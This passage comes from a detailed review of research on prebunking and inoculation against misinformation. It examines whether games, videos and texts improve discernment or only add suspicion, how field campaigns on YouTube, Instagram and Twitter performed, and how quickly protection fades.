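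| Change from before to after (SD) | Players | Controls | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | +0.17 | +0.09 | 0.08 (p = 0.61) |
| Tendency to call items false | +0.57 | +0.16 | 0.41 (p = 0.01) |

Like group A, the players had mostly become more suspicious.

One exception was the largest dataset, with 13,564 players of *Bad News*. The area under the curve rose from 0.88 to 0.91, and players trusted the false headlines less while trusting the true ones about as much as before. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the choice of headlines. The two true ones, that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union, were already well known. Players rated their reliability at an average of 6.1 out of 7 before the game, so playing it was unlikely to change their ratings much. The false headlines were much more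 obscure, such as one claiming that a pay dispute would delay the last season of *Game of Thrones*.

A smaller experiment used true headlines that were as obscure as the false ones, including one about poor television ratings for the Super Bowl. Players came to doubt both true and false headlines, and their ability to tell them apart did not improve significantly. The original paper had not mentioned the true headlines.

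This is a good reason to doubt the early claims about the games, but it does not prove the title's claim that they "do not improve discrimination". The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.22 to 0.38 for the difference of 0.08, so the data are compatible with a gain as large as the 0.20 that Lu and colleagues found. Several of the experiments also had only two or three true items, which is too few to show much about how well someone recognises true news. The experiment with the Super Bowl headline had 18 false items and 3 true ones.

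A change in the bias measure doesn't always mean harm, either. Group B's c fell from 0.14 to 0 because the group flagged more items overall, even though it doubted no more of the true items than before. A better test of harm is whether people doubt more of the true items after the inoculation.

### Warnings and tips that spread doubt

Other kinds of intervention do make people doubt true information. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw simulated social media posts containing a fact-check, tips for spotting misinformation or news coverage of the misinformation problem, and then rated true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, most posts reduced belief in both false and true claims. In Hong Kong,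 the effects were not significant.

Hoes and colleagues had suspected that the negative tone of such messages was to blame, so they also tested gentler versions, including one that gave tips for recognising biased reporting instead of fake news. The gentler versions did no better. In the United States, where the researchers surveyed people again a week later, both the benefit and the harm had disappeared.

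Hoes and colleagues did not test inoculation, though critics of inoculation sometimes cite their experiment as evidence against it. Stafford's essay on the dispute, *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls the experiment an independent demonstration that inoculation shifts bias and not discrimination. The tips are a form of prebunking and the closest of the treatments to inoculation, but they lack the weakened example and refutation that define it. A fall in belief in true claims also doesn't show that discrimination stayed the same, because belief in false claims may have fallen further.

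Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an earlier study, more relevant to forewarning, in which a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in both true and false headlines. Such a warning makes people suspicious without helping them decide what to suspect. A notice that chatbots may try to mislead you, the simplest defence against AI persuasion, could have the same effect.

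### The reply, and why it has not settled the matter

Supporters of inoculation answered with a much larger reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, and that neither increased response bias.

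This is stronger evidence than the 2023 reanalysis because it covers videos as well as games, and because it estimates the results for all participants and experiments in a single model, which works better when each person has given only a few ratings. Stafford, who is openly impressed by it, notes that inoculated people did better across the whole range of thresholds, which means that among both generally trusting and generally suspicious people, the inoculated ones make fewer mistakes.

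Stafford's remaining doubt is that the 33 experiments come from one extended research group, and pooling more of them would not remove a flaw they share. For example, the misinformation in them might have unrealistically clear signs of being false, so that participants learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging ordinary news. In a reply to a reader, Stafford adds that participants might simply learn to pay more attention to an item's source.

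The same doubt applies to the discernment figure in Lu and colleagues' 2023 meta-analysis. All 12 experiments behind it come from five papers co-written by Sander van der Linden. He is a Cambridge psychologist, the most prominent supporter of inoculation and a senior author of the reply. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had reanalysed three of those papers. The favourable and unfavourable results therefore rest partly on the same data, and the meta-analysis does not independently confirm the favourable ones.

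For the other outcomes, Lu and colleagues did compare van der Linden's group with other researchers and found no significant difference. If anything, the other researchers reported larger effects on the credibility of misinformation (−0.41 against −0.29), so there is no sign that the group exaggerates its results. But there are too few discernment tests designed by researchers outside the group.

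A preprint that draws on a wider range of work, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reached the opposite conclusion. It combines individual data from 30,530 participants in 30 experiments, using a network meta-analysis, which can compare two interventions that no experiment tested side by side if each was tested against a common alternative. Inoculation and media literacy training did not improve discrimination, and both made people more likely to call items false. Paying people for correct answers improved discrimination without adding suspicion. This suggests that some mistakes come from lack of effort, which training people to recognise manipulation techniques would not fix.

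The two large analyses are of similar size and use the same theory, so sample size is not a reason to prefer one over the other. They differ in which experiments they include and how they combine the results. The preprint also reports that discrimination did improve three to four weeks after the interventions. This is odd, since the effects of persuasion and training usually fade, and it may only mean that the few experiments with long follow-ups differed from the rest.

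In December 2024, an independent team, Pfänder and colleagues, registered a study that could settle the question, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* They plan to collect individual-level data from experiments on all kinds of interventions and compute the changes in d′ and c for each one. Fixing the method in advance gives them less freedom to arrive at the answer they prefer. Their interim results, presented in June 2025 in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, covered 13 experiments on interventions such as warning labels and media literacy, but none on inoculation. They concluded that it was not yet clear whether such interventions help people tell true from false or just make them more sceptical. Final results do not seem to have appeared yet.

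Individual experiments suggest that whether prebunking sharpens judgment or only adds suspicion depends on the inoculation. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (2025) reports tests of three videos about faulty arguments. The video on moving the goalposts (demanding more evidence after someone has supplied what was asked for) appeared to increase distrust of relevant content in general. The other two did not change how people saw sound arguments.

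*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports a more reassuring result. People who received one of the inoculations, focused on accuracy, were slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action (0.11 SD). Any change in how they judged true statements, whether these supported climate action or argued for delay, was too small to matter. We would expect this pattern if the inoculation sharpened judgment without adding suspicion, but the effect is tiny and comes from an exploratory analysis.

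Prebunking therefore probably makes people slightly better at telling true items from false ones, at least when the items are the kind that an inoculation's developers write. It is less certain how much of this gain carries over to ordinary news. The 0.20 SD from the 2023 meta-analysis is the most that it would be wise to assume, and the true figure could well be lower. A new inoculation might also add suspicion, so anyone who produces one, with or without AI, needs to test it on true items that people don't already know to be true.

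### Spotting a technique is not the same as judging truth

Part of the disagreement comes from what technique-based inoculation teaches. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues developed five short videos about common manipulation techniques, such as emotionally manipulative language. Someone who has watched the video on emotional language should be better at noticing it, but that won't always help them tell true stories from false ones, because true stories can also be emotional and some false ones aren't.

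Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024), tested whether teaching people to spot emotional manipulation also helps them judge whether headlines are true. They based the headlines on real examples of true and false news and varied whether each one was emotionally manipulative, so that emotion gave no clue to the truth. The inoculation helped people recognise emotional manipulation but not tell true headlines from false ones.

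An accuracy prompt, which gets people to think about whether what they are reading is accurate, also did not improve discernment on its own. Combining it with inoculation did, mainly by increasing belief in the true headlines. One plausible explanation is that people who have just learned about manipulation judge a headline by its style unless something reminds them to consider whether it is true. The prompt would add only a few seconds of reading to an AI-written inoculation.

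Beth Goldberg and Stephan Lewandowsky worked on both this study and the original videos. The result deserves particular weight because it is hard to dismiss as the work of people who wanted inoculation to fail.

Manipulation techniques are some guide to falsehood in real life, unlike in this experiment. The consensus statement by van der Linden and colleagues cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional arguments in health misinformation than in factual information. But emotional language is still a poor test when false items are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items are false, and that 40% of false items and 20% of true ones use emotional language. Then 20 false items and 190 true ones are emotional, and someone who rejected every emotional item would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

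Supporters of technique-based inoculation can reply that the right standard is manipulation rather than truth. Van der Linden and colleagues define misinformation by signs of manipulation, whether or not the claim is false. Their example is a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was true, but there was no evidence at the time that the vaccine had caused the death. The article became the most shared story on Facebook in early 2021, and by one estimate it damaged attitudes to vaccination far more than the misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged.

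They are right that a true headline can mislead, but the results of discernment tests then depend on how researchers classify such headlines. A participant who distrusts the headline about the doctor is marked wrong if the test is about truth and right if it is about manipulation. An inoculation that teaches people to recognise techniques will naturally do better on the second kind of test. So when Simchon and colleagues report better discrimination between "reliable and unreliable" news, participants may not have become better at telling true from false.

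Issue-based inoculation largely avoids this problem, because it tells people which claims are false and why.

Learning to spot manipulation techniques is likely to be less help in judging what is true with a persuasive chatbot than with headlines, because a chatbot that politely lists facts uses no obvious technique for the user to notice. Prebunking could teach people that true statements can be selected to mislead, but they still wouldn't be able to see what the chatbot had left out.

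## What prebunking campaigns have achieved on real platforms

Inoculation videos run as advertisements on social media platforms, and most people skip them. Trials on YouTube show that viewers become slightly better at naming the technique a video teaches, at least for a day or two. In the largest campaign, which reached over 120 million people, the share of correct answers rose by about 1.5 percentage points. An Instagram trial reported a far larger gain, but its design makes the figure hard to trust. Nobody has yet shown that a prebunking advertisement changed what people believed or how they voted, and the one trial that tracked what people shared had data too noisy to show whether their sharing changed.

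### Two videos on YouTube

Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of their five inoculation videos as advertisements on YouTube, one about emotional language and the other about false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others. They had designed the videos with Jigsaw, a Google unit, and picked these two because they had worked well in the laboratory. The audience was American adults who had recently watched at least one political or news video. In 15 days, YouTube showed the advertisements to about 5.4 million people, and 967,347 of them watched for at least 30 seconds.

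YouTube asked a random 30% of those viewers a single question, typically about 18 hours later. They had to read a headline and pick the technique it contained from four possible answers. For a headline claiming that caffeine either keeps people awake for four hours or does nothing, the right answer was a false dichotomy. In total, 11,432 viewers answered, as did 11,200 comparable users who had seen neither video.

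The viewers did slightly better. Roozenbeek and colleagues put the average gain at about 5%, though some of the same researchers later described it as 5% to 10%. The statistics support the lower figure. They report the difference as Cohen's h, which compares two shares of correct answers, p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

For small differences, the gap in percentage points is at most half of h, and it is largest when about half of people answer correctly. The overall h of 0.09 therefore corresponds to a gain of at most about 4.5 points. The gain was at most 2.5 points for the video on emotional language and 6.5 for the one on false dichotomies, and only one of the six headlines could have produced a gain of 10 points. The overall h was also just below 0.10, which the researchers had declared in advance was the smallest effect they would consider interesting.

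Even 4.5 points may overstate the effect. Everyone in the treated group had chosen to watch at least 30 seconds of a lesson on manipulation, while the control group included people who would have skipped it. Every headline also contained a manipulation technique, so viewers who had only become more suspicious would avoid the answer "none of these" and score better.

If the videos had no effect on the 82% who didn't watch for 30 seconds, the average gain across everyone who was shown them was less than one point.

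### The Instagram trial

The trial by van der Linden and colleagues, which used the 19-second yoga video, appears to have gone much better. In six days in February 2025, the advertisement reached 375,597 Instagram users in the United Kingdom aged 18 to 34, and 45,285 of them watched at least half of it. Between one and ten days later, these viewers received a poll that showed an invented headline and offered two answers. A control group that had not seen the video received the same poll. The researchers polled both groups again in July:

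| | Watched at least half the video | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in February | 403 | 403 |
| Share of people polled who answered | 0.85% | 0.34% |
| Correct answers | 59.6% | 38.2% |
| Answers in July | 244 | 432 |
| Share of people polled who answered | 0.62% | 0.27% |
| Correct answers | 66.4% | 44.0% |

The gap in February was 21 points (95% confidence interval 15 to 28), so chance is not a plausible explanation. Guessing would have produced 50% correct answers. The control group scored 38%, which means that most of them preferred the wrong answer, while the viewers scored 60%, only ten points better than guessing. Because the test used only one headline, there is no way to know whether viewers had learned to spot emotional manipulation in general or whether that headline happened to suit the video.

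The bigger problem is that the researchers chose whom to poll differently in the treated and control groups. Instagram's advertising tools do not allow random assignment, so the researchers put people born in April, July and October in the control group. This was a sensible substitute, because people born in April are unlikely to differ from people born in May. But the researchers then polled only the 12% of the treated group who had watched at least half of the video, and they could not identify the equivalent 12% of the control group. They could have done so by showing the control group an unrelated video and polling those who watched at least half of it.

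The response rates suggest that the two groups differed. People who had watched the video were two and a half times as likely to answer the poll and about three times as likely to click on a link below it to learn more (0.31% against 0.11%). Van der Linden and colleagues interpret the extra clicks as a sign that the video made people seek information. A simpler explanation is that people who watch an educational advertisement on Instagram are also more likely to respond to other things there, since the number of clicks per 100 poll answers was nearly the same among viewers (36) and in the control group (32).

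It is unclear how much of the 21-point gap this selection explains. The YouTube trial selected its viewers in a similar way and found only a small gap, so selection doesn't necessarily produce a large one. If the video caused the whole gap, the average gain across everyone the advertisement reached would be 12% of 21 points, or about 2.6.

In July, people who had watched the video in February were still better at this task than people who had not. They may have remembered the lesson for five months, or they may have already been better at the task before they watched the video. The gap did not shrink at all, which fits the second explanation better, because the effects of inoculation usually fade, whereas a difference that existed beforehand would not be expected to.

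The researchers also didn't follow the same individuals. They sampled from such large groups that they think it unlikely many people answered both polls. Both groups scored six to seven points higher in July without any further training, which may mean that keener people answered the second time. The treated group also lost more respondents, and van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that those who remained may have been more motivated. So the July poll can't show how much any viewer remembered or how quickly they forgot.

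### The campaign around the 2024 European elections

The largest campaign took place around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Moonshot, an organisation that works against online harms, ran it with Google and Jigsaw and described it in *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*. In each of the campaign's three animated videos, a detective spots a manipulation technique: scapegoating, decontextualisation (taking information out of context) or discrediting (attacking a person's or group's reputation). The advertisements targeted people aged 45 and over and ran on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in France, Germany, Italy, Belgium and Poland from 15 May to 19 June. They reached more than 120 million people.

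That number doesn't measure whether the videos worked, so the campaign asked a random sample of YouTube viewers one multiple-choice question within 48 hours of seeing the videos and compared their answers with those of people who had not seen them. With 304,565 respondents in four countries, this was by far the largest test of prebunking on a platform. Viewers recognised the techniques 1.53% more often, which Moonshot treats as percentage points in its calculations. The video on discrediting had no effect in Germany or Poland, and the one on scapegoating had no effect in Poland.

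Moonshot also says that at least 1.5 million viewers became better at recognising manipulation, a figure it calculated by multiplying the gain for each video by the number of people the video reached. Here, recognising manipulation means naming the technique in one headline up to two days after seeing an advertisement. Nobody checked how many viewers could still do so when they voted.

The campaign helps estimate how much an effect shrinks outside the laboratory. Moonshot later asked paid participants in an online experiment the same kind of question, and the videos raised correct answers by roughly ten points, about six times as much as on YouTube. Moonshot reports a similar ratio, of five or six to one, for earlier prebunking videos. Without a field trial, a reasonable first guess at an advertisement's effect is the laboratory gain in recognising techniques divided by six.

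### The same videos in a 12-country experiment

Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, report that online experiment in full. It took place three months after the elections, so it tests the videos rather than the campaign. Nearly 20,000 people aged 45 and over watched either one of the prebunking videos or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. They rated how manipulative headlines and statements were, said whether they would share them, and picked the technique each one used, if any.

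The 50-second videos improved how well people's ratings distinguished manipulative items from harmless ones, by 0.08 to 0.12 SD. People rated the manipulative items as more manipulative, but their ratings of the harmless ones did not change, so the videos did not simply make them more suspicious of everything. Of the 20-second versions, only the one on discrediting improved these ratings. This matters because Moonshot suggests that short videos may be the better way to reach large numbers of people, since platforms can force them to watch a 20-second advertisement to the end.

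The effects on naming the technique look much larger, but they are misleading. These are the results for the 50-second videos, in SD:

| Technique | Correct answers on manipulative items | Correct answers on harmless items | Reported "technique discernment" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scapegoating | +0.36 | −0.20 | +0.38 |
| Decontextualisation | +0.32 | −0.19 | +0.35 |
| Discrediting | +0.21 | −0.13 | +0.20 |

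Viewers became better at naming a technique when there was one, but they also saw techniques in harmless items more often. These false alarms raised their discernment score when they should have lowered it, because Biddlestone and colleagues subtracted correct answers on harmless items from correct answers on manipulative ones. A person who answered everything correctly would score 0 (100 − 100), while someone who called every item scapegoating would score 100 (100 − 0).

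The score is H − (1 − F), or H + F − 1, where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, so it rises as people become more suspicious. H − F would measure judgment instead. When the effects are converted back from standard deviations, the scapegoating video raised H by about 14 percentage points and F by about 8, so H − F rose by only about 6.

Moonshot concludes from the experiment that the videos did not make people distrust accurate information. The ratings support this, but the answers about techniques do not. Perhaps people who have just learned a word like "scapegoating" apply it too widely without trusting the item less. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that the other wrong answers, such as "appeal to conflict", may also have confused people.

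The videos improved sharing decisions by 0.07 to 0.18 standard deviations (SD), but mostly by making people more willing to share harmless items. Only the 50-second video on decontextualisation made people less willing to share manipulative items, by 0.04 SD, and the one on scapegoating made them more willing, by 0.07 SD. These effects would do little to reduce the amount of misinformation in circulation.

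Ratings improved in Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Poland, but not detectably in the other seven countries. Some of the samples in those seven were small. In Ireland and Bulgaria, for example, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 SD or larger, so the videos may have worked there as well as anywhere else.

More worryingly, the videos worked better for people with more education, according to Moonshot's figures. The scapegoating video improved discernment by 3.7% among people with more education and 0.6% among those with less. The video on discrediting improved it by 2.8% and 0.15%, respectively. Biddlestone and colleagues warn that prebunking could widen the gap between the people who are best and worst protected.

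Of the participants who watched a prebunking video in the experiment, only about 3% said they recalled seeing it, or another from the campaign, in the previous three months. At least six in ten participants lived in countries where the advertisements had run, and Moonshot says the advertisements reached every YouTube user in the target age group there. The question was imperfect because most of the campaign had run slightly more than three months earlier, but such a low figure suggests that few people had paid much attention.

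### Whether people share less misinformation

Naming a technique is only useful if it changes something else, and sharing is the easiest behaviour to observe on a platform. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) tried to measure changes in sharing on Twitter in 2021 and 2022. They compiled a list of 967,640 accounts that followed people whose posts other users had flagged as misinformation. They aimed a 30-second version of the video on emotional language at some of these accounts and an unrelated video about children's learning at others. Then they tracked the emotions in people's posts and the reliability of the news sites they linked to.

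The two studies found no meaningful difference between groups. In the first, about 0.47% of the posts with links led to unreliable sites in both groups. A follow-up survey also found no improvement in spotting manipulation, but it had only 68 usable responses.

The trial had little chance of detecting an effect on sharing. To protect users' privacy, Twitter targeted only about 30% of the accounts on the researchers' list and replaced the rest with similar users. About a quarter of the targeted users saw the video, so at most 7.5% of the people whose posts the researchers analysed had seen it, and nobody knew which ones. If the video cut links to unreliable sites by a tenth among those who saw it, the share for the whole group would fall from 0.47% to about 0.466%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance even with eight million posts in each group. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues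 therefore do not claim to have shown that the video has no effect on sharing.

The researchers compared posts from before and after the start of the campaign. They found significant effects in some time windows but not in others, and some of these effects pointed in opposite directions. Someone who chose one window after seeing the results could have reached almost any conclusion, including that the campaign had succeeded.

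Even a perfect trial might find little effect on sharing. Few people share misinformation, and Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues cite research suggesting that most of those who do are acting out of partisanship or habit rather than by mistake. Inoculation can only help with the mistakes, and only if the person watches the video and then sees misinformation before forgetting the lesson. They conclude that preventing people from being misled may be a better aim than stopping them from sharing. That aim is also more relevant to AI persuasion, since a chatbot can change someone's mind without that person posting about it.

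*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) reports randomised trials of advertisements with simple accuracy reminders, a different kind of message from inoculation, with 33,043,471 people on Facebook and 75,763 on Twitter. The advertisements reduced the sharing of misinformation, and the trials show that it is possible to measure sharing properly on a platform.

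Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues also describe an exploratory Twitter study of a quiz about spotting fake accounts. People who took it retweeted less of everything for a week, which may mean they had become unsure what to trust.

Some researchers avoid the problems of real platforms by building a simulated feed, where they control what each participant sees. Van der Linden and colleagues cite two such experiments on inoculation and describe the results as mixed. Participants still know they are in a study, so these experiments can't replace a field trial.

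Google was involved in all four projects that tested inoculation videos, so none of the trials was independent of the company whose videos were being tested. Its Jigsaw unit helped make the YouTube videos, funded the Instagram trial and co-ran the European campaign, and a Google employee was among the researchers on the Twitter studies. The researchers still published disappointing results, such as the missed threshold on YouTube and the failure on Twitter.

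### Beliefs about election fraud

None of the advertising trials measured whether prebunking videos reduced people's belief in a false claim or changed how they voted. The best evidence on beliefs comes from survey experiments such as those in Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, which tested issue-based prebunking against claims of widespread election fraud in the United States and Brazil.

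Before the 2022 US midterm elections, some participants read how officials keep elections secure, together with a warning that they might hear false claims about fraud. Others read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected Donald Trump's claims that fraud cost him the 2020 election. A control group read something unrelated. These are the shares who then said that Joe Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner in 2020:

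| | All participants | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control group | 71.8% | 32.5% |
| Prebunking | 75.4% | 38.5% |
| Republican sources | 76.1% | 43.8% |

These are meaningful changes on a subject where many people have firm views, and they were larger among the people most inclined to believe in fraud. For the 2020 election, the message amounted to debunking, since participants had been hearing the claims for two years. It also increased confidence in the vote count for the upcoming midterms. But participants read the text because they were taking a survey. If the effect on belief shrank as much outside the laboratory as the effect on recognising techniques did, the overall gain would fall from 3.6 points to 0.6.

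Some effects of prebunking lasted until December, when Carey and colleagues surveyed the same people again. Those who had read the prebunking message still gave lower estimates of how common fraud had been in 2020, while the effects of the Republican sources had mostly become too small to detect. The researchers ran a similar experiment in Brazil after the 2022 presidential election. Prebunking increased confidence in elections and reduced belief in fraud more consistently than statements by allies of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, did.

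A third experiment, in the United States, tested whether the warning was necessary. Prebunking increased confidence in elections and reduced belief in fraud only when the researchers left the warning out, although including it helped people tell true statements about fraud from false ones. Carey and colleagues conclude that prebunking worked mainly because it gave people new facts about election security, which a 19-second advertisement has little room for.

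Sending people information regularly would allow more detail. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What we know about reducing misinformation* summarises field studies of prebunking services that people subscribe to, and reports that participants became better at identifying misinformation than control groups. However, these services reach only people who sign up, who may already be more careful than most about what they believe.

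## How long protection lasts and whether it carries over to new subjects

Inoculation wears off quickly. In the best experiments, a text lost about half its effect in eight days, and a short video with no follow-up had no detectable effect after two weeks. Reminders help, particularly when they repeat what the lesson taught. Protection carries over to new claims on the same subject, and probably to new subjects that involve the same manipulation technique. The evidence that it carries over to other techniques is poor.

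### Five experiments over a month

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 11,759 Americans on how long protection lasts. One experiment used a text about climate change, another the game *Bad News*, and three the video about emotional language that had also run on YouTube. The researchers tested people straight away, after about ten days or after about a month, and gave some of them a booster around day ten.

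The text experiment is the closest to McGuire's design. Its 1,825 participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change (the correct answer is 97%). A misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree lowered the control group's average estimate from 84.3% to 79.5%. Among people who had just read an inoculation message, the average rose from 84.7% to 92.1% despite the petition. Other groups read the petition 8 or 29 days after the message. Each person took only one test after the message, so nobody could benefit from practice.

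These are the effects compared with the control groups, in SD. The figures for video come from the fifth experiment:

| Format | Straight away | After 8–9 days | After 29 days, no booster | After 29 days, with a booster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

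The text lost half of its effect in the first eight days but only about a quarter of what remained in the next three weeks. People forget most things in this pattern. After 29 days, the inoculated group's estimates were still about 5 points higher than the control group's, down from about 12 at the start. But the evidence that any effect remained was weak. In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the data were only about twice as likely if the message still had an effect as if it had none. The test was also fairly easy, because people only had to remember roughly what the message had told them about the scientific consensus.

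The booster for the text was a repeat of the whole message on day 8. The difference between the two groups' effects (0.48 SD and 0.28 SD) was not statistically significant.

The data don't really establish the abstract's claim that the effects of games seem to fade faster than those of texts. The game's effect after nine days had a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.50, so it could easily have been as large as the text's 0.38. Only 674 people completed the game experiment, about 135 in each group instead of the planned 220. The researchers also measured only how reliable people found misleading posts, so some of the large initial effect may have been greater suspicion of posts in general.

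The text and game experiments each lost nearly half of the participants who were due to return after a month, and the fifth experiment lost 60% between the first test and the last. Dropout differed by less than ten percentage points between groups, so the comparisons with the control groups are probably fair. But people who complete every part of a month-long study are likely to be more conscientious than the average YouTube viewer, and the lesson may fade faster among everyone else.

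### Two answers about video

The paper's abstract says the effect of video inoculation can last a month, but its discussion says the effects of videos and games were no longer significant within two weeks unless people got a booster. IFLScience's article *Psychological booster shots could inoculate against misinformation* reported the two-week figure.

The third and fifth experiments gave different results on how long the video's effect lasts, and this seems to be because of when people took the test. In the third, each of the 2,219 participants rated a set of social media posts once, either right after the video or two weeks later. In the fifth, everyone rated posts right after the video and again 29 days later, and the effect survived. Maertens and colleagues count the first round of ratings as a kind of booster, since it made people practise what they had just learned.

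A video followed by a practice test can work for a month, while a video alone probably stops working within two weeks. Campaigns should plan for the shorter period, because almost nobody who sees an advertisement takes a test afterwards.

Even the month-long result may overstate how much of the video's effect lasted. Maertens and colleagues say that viewers kept 78% of the original effect without a booster. However, they measured the original effect on all 5,703 people who took the first test, and the later one on the 2,220 who stayed to the end. If the people who stayed had initially learned more than the rest, they lost more than 22% of the effect.

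### When a test acts as a reminder

*Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of practice directly. In an experiment with 503 people, some participants rated social media posts immediately after an inoculation video and again 48 hours later, while others rated them only after 48 hours. At 48 hours, those who had taken the immediate test were still better than the control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones, by 0.42 SD, compared with 0.01 SD for those who had not. A second experiment, with 673 people and a game instead of a video, gave very similar results and suggested that the immediate test works by strengthening people's memory of the lesson.

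The groups were small enough that a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, and YouTube viewers who took no immediate test showed a small gain about 18 hours after seeing a video. Even so, when a study tests the same people right after the lesson and again later, the later result reflects both the lesson and the practice they got from the first test.

Repeated testing can strengthen the effect of prebunking, which complicates some of the more encouraging findings on duration. The Americans who read Carey and colleagues' prebunking message before the midterms still gave lower estimates of election fraud in December, but they had also answered questions about fraud right after reading it. (The five-month Instagram finding has a different limitation, because the trial did not follow individuals.) Early work on *Bad News* also tested people repeatedly. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation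 against misinformation*, by Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, compared its players with people who played *Tetris*, in three experiments with 151 to 194 participants each. Repeated testing boosted the effect, so the later text and game experiments tested each inoculated person only once after the lesson.

The same finding is good news for anyone designing a prebunking programme, because practice questions cost little and a website or chatbot could add a few to every lesson. Capewell and colleagues also found no evidence that showing people unrelated videos alongside the lesson weakened it, so it may still work in a busy feed. However, many people may not answer the questions, since most users don't watch even half of a 19-second advertisement.

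### Forgetting or fading alarm

McGuire's theory suggests that protection might fade because people become less alarmed over time. In what Maertens and colleagues call the motivation model, an inoculation makes people feel threatened by misinformation, which motivates them to resist it, and protection fades as that motivation wears off. Under this model, a fresh warning should restore protection. In the memory model, people resist only as long as they remember the refutation or the manipulation trick they were taught, so a booster has to teach the content again.

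The researchers favour a combination of the two, which they call the memory-motivation model. In this model, motivation helps people learn and remember the lesson, but memory mainly determines how long the protection lasts. The idea first appeared in Maertens's doctoral thesis, *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2022).

To compare the models, Maertens and colleagues asked people 12 questions about the lesson, such as which example of an emotional headline the video had given. They also asked how motivated people felt to resist misinformation, then estimated how much of the inoculation's effect was due to memory and how much to motivation. Memory was the strongest predictor of protection in all three formats. Motivation also contributed in the text and video experiments, but in the game experiment it mattered only because motivated people remembered more.

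The fifth experiment tried to pull memory and motivation apart. About nine days after the first video, everyone watched another one. One version had emotional music and warned people about manipulative content, but did not explain how the manipulation works. Another version had the explanation without the music or the warning. These are the effects on discernment at 29 days, compared with people who had seen only unrelated videos:

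| Second video | Effect at 29 days (SD) |
| --- | --- |
| Unrelated video (no booster) | 0.23 |
| Warning without explanation | 0.26 |
| The original video again | 0.25 |
| Explanation without warning | 0.44 |

The explanation was the only booster with a clear benefit. Its advantage over no booster was 0.21 SD, or about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Reminding people of the threat had no measurable benefit, as the University of Oxford concluded in a press release. This doesn't show that motivation is unimportant, because the warning video failed to make people more motivated (0.02 SD). John Banas, a communication researcher who reviewed the paper, doubted that the video could ever have worked. He argued in the published *Peer Review File* that people who feel threatened still need some content to think about. In McGuire's theory, too, feeling threatened only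 serves to motivate people to do that thinking.

Other results don't fit well with the idea that memory explains everything. Watching the original video again improved memory scores slightly more than the explanation did (0.33 SD against 0.27), yet it hardly improved discernment. The booster for the game raised memory by 0.54 SD compared with playing once, but the boosted players still had no detectable protection at 29 days. Perhaps the memory questions tested the wrong things, since someone can remember an example from a video without being able to use the lesson. The researchers also did not randomise memory itself. People who pay close attention will remember more of a lesson and judge posts more carefully, even if one does not cause the other.

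Forgetting is still the best available explanation for most of the loss of protection over time, so a reminder should explain the manipulation technique or repeat the refutation. Another warning that misinformation is dangerous will probably do little.

Another reviewer objected to the comparison with vaccines, since nobody would call a vaccine's protection long-term if it lasted 30 days. The researchers replied that in memory research, "long-term" usually means anything beyond a few seconds, and they added a caveat to the paper. They also predicted that with more than five boosters, protection would last for many months. This is a reasonable guess based on what psychologists know about learning, but the researchers gave nobody more than one booster in their experiments.

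### Doubt that fades after the attack

People can also doubt a claim when they read it and come to believe it later. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes experiments in which participants at first believed headlines with sensational openings less than plain ones. After 54 days, their belief in the sensational headlines had risen and their initial scepticism had worn off. The same happened in a second experiment after only two weeks.

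Presumably people remembered the claim but forgot the wording that had made them suspicious. If so, a technique-based lesson has a weakness that most trials would miss, because the trials end once people have rated the posts. Distrusting a post because it is emotional doesn't teach someone whether its claim is true, so also learning why the claim is false gives them something more lasting to remember.

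### New claims on the same subject

Rebutting one rumour about postal ballots may help with another, but it won't help with a rumour about vaccines. A technique such as scapegoating, by contrast, looks much the same on any subject.

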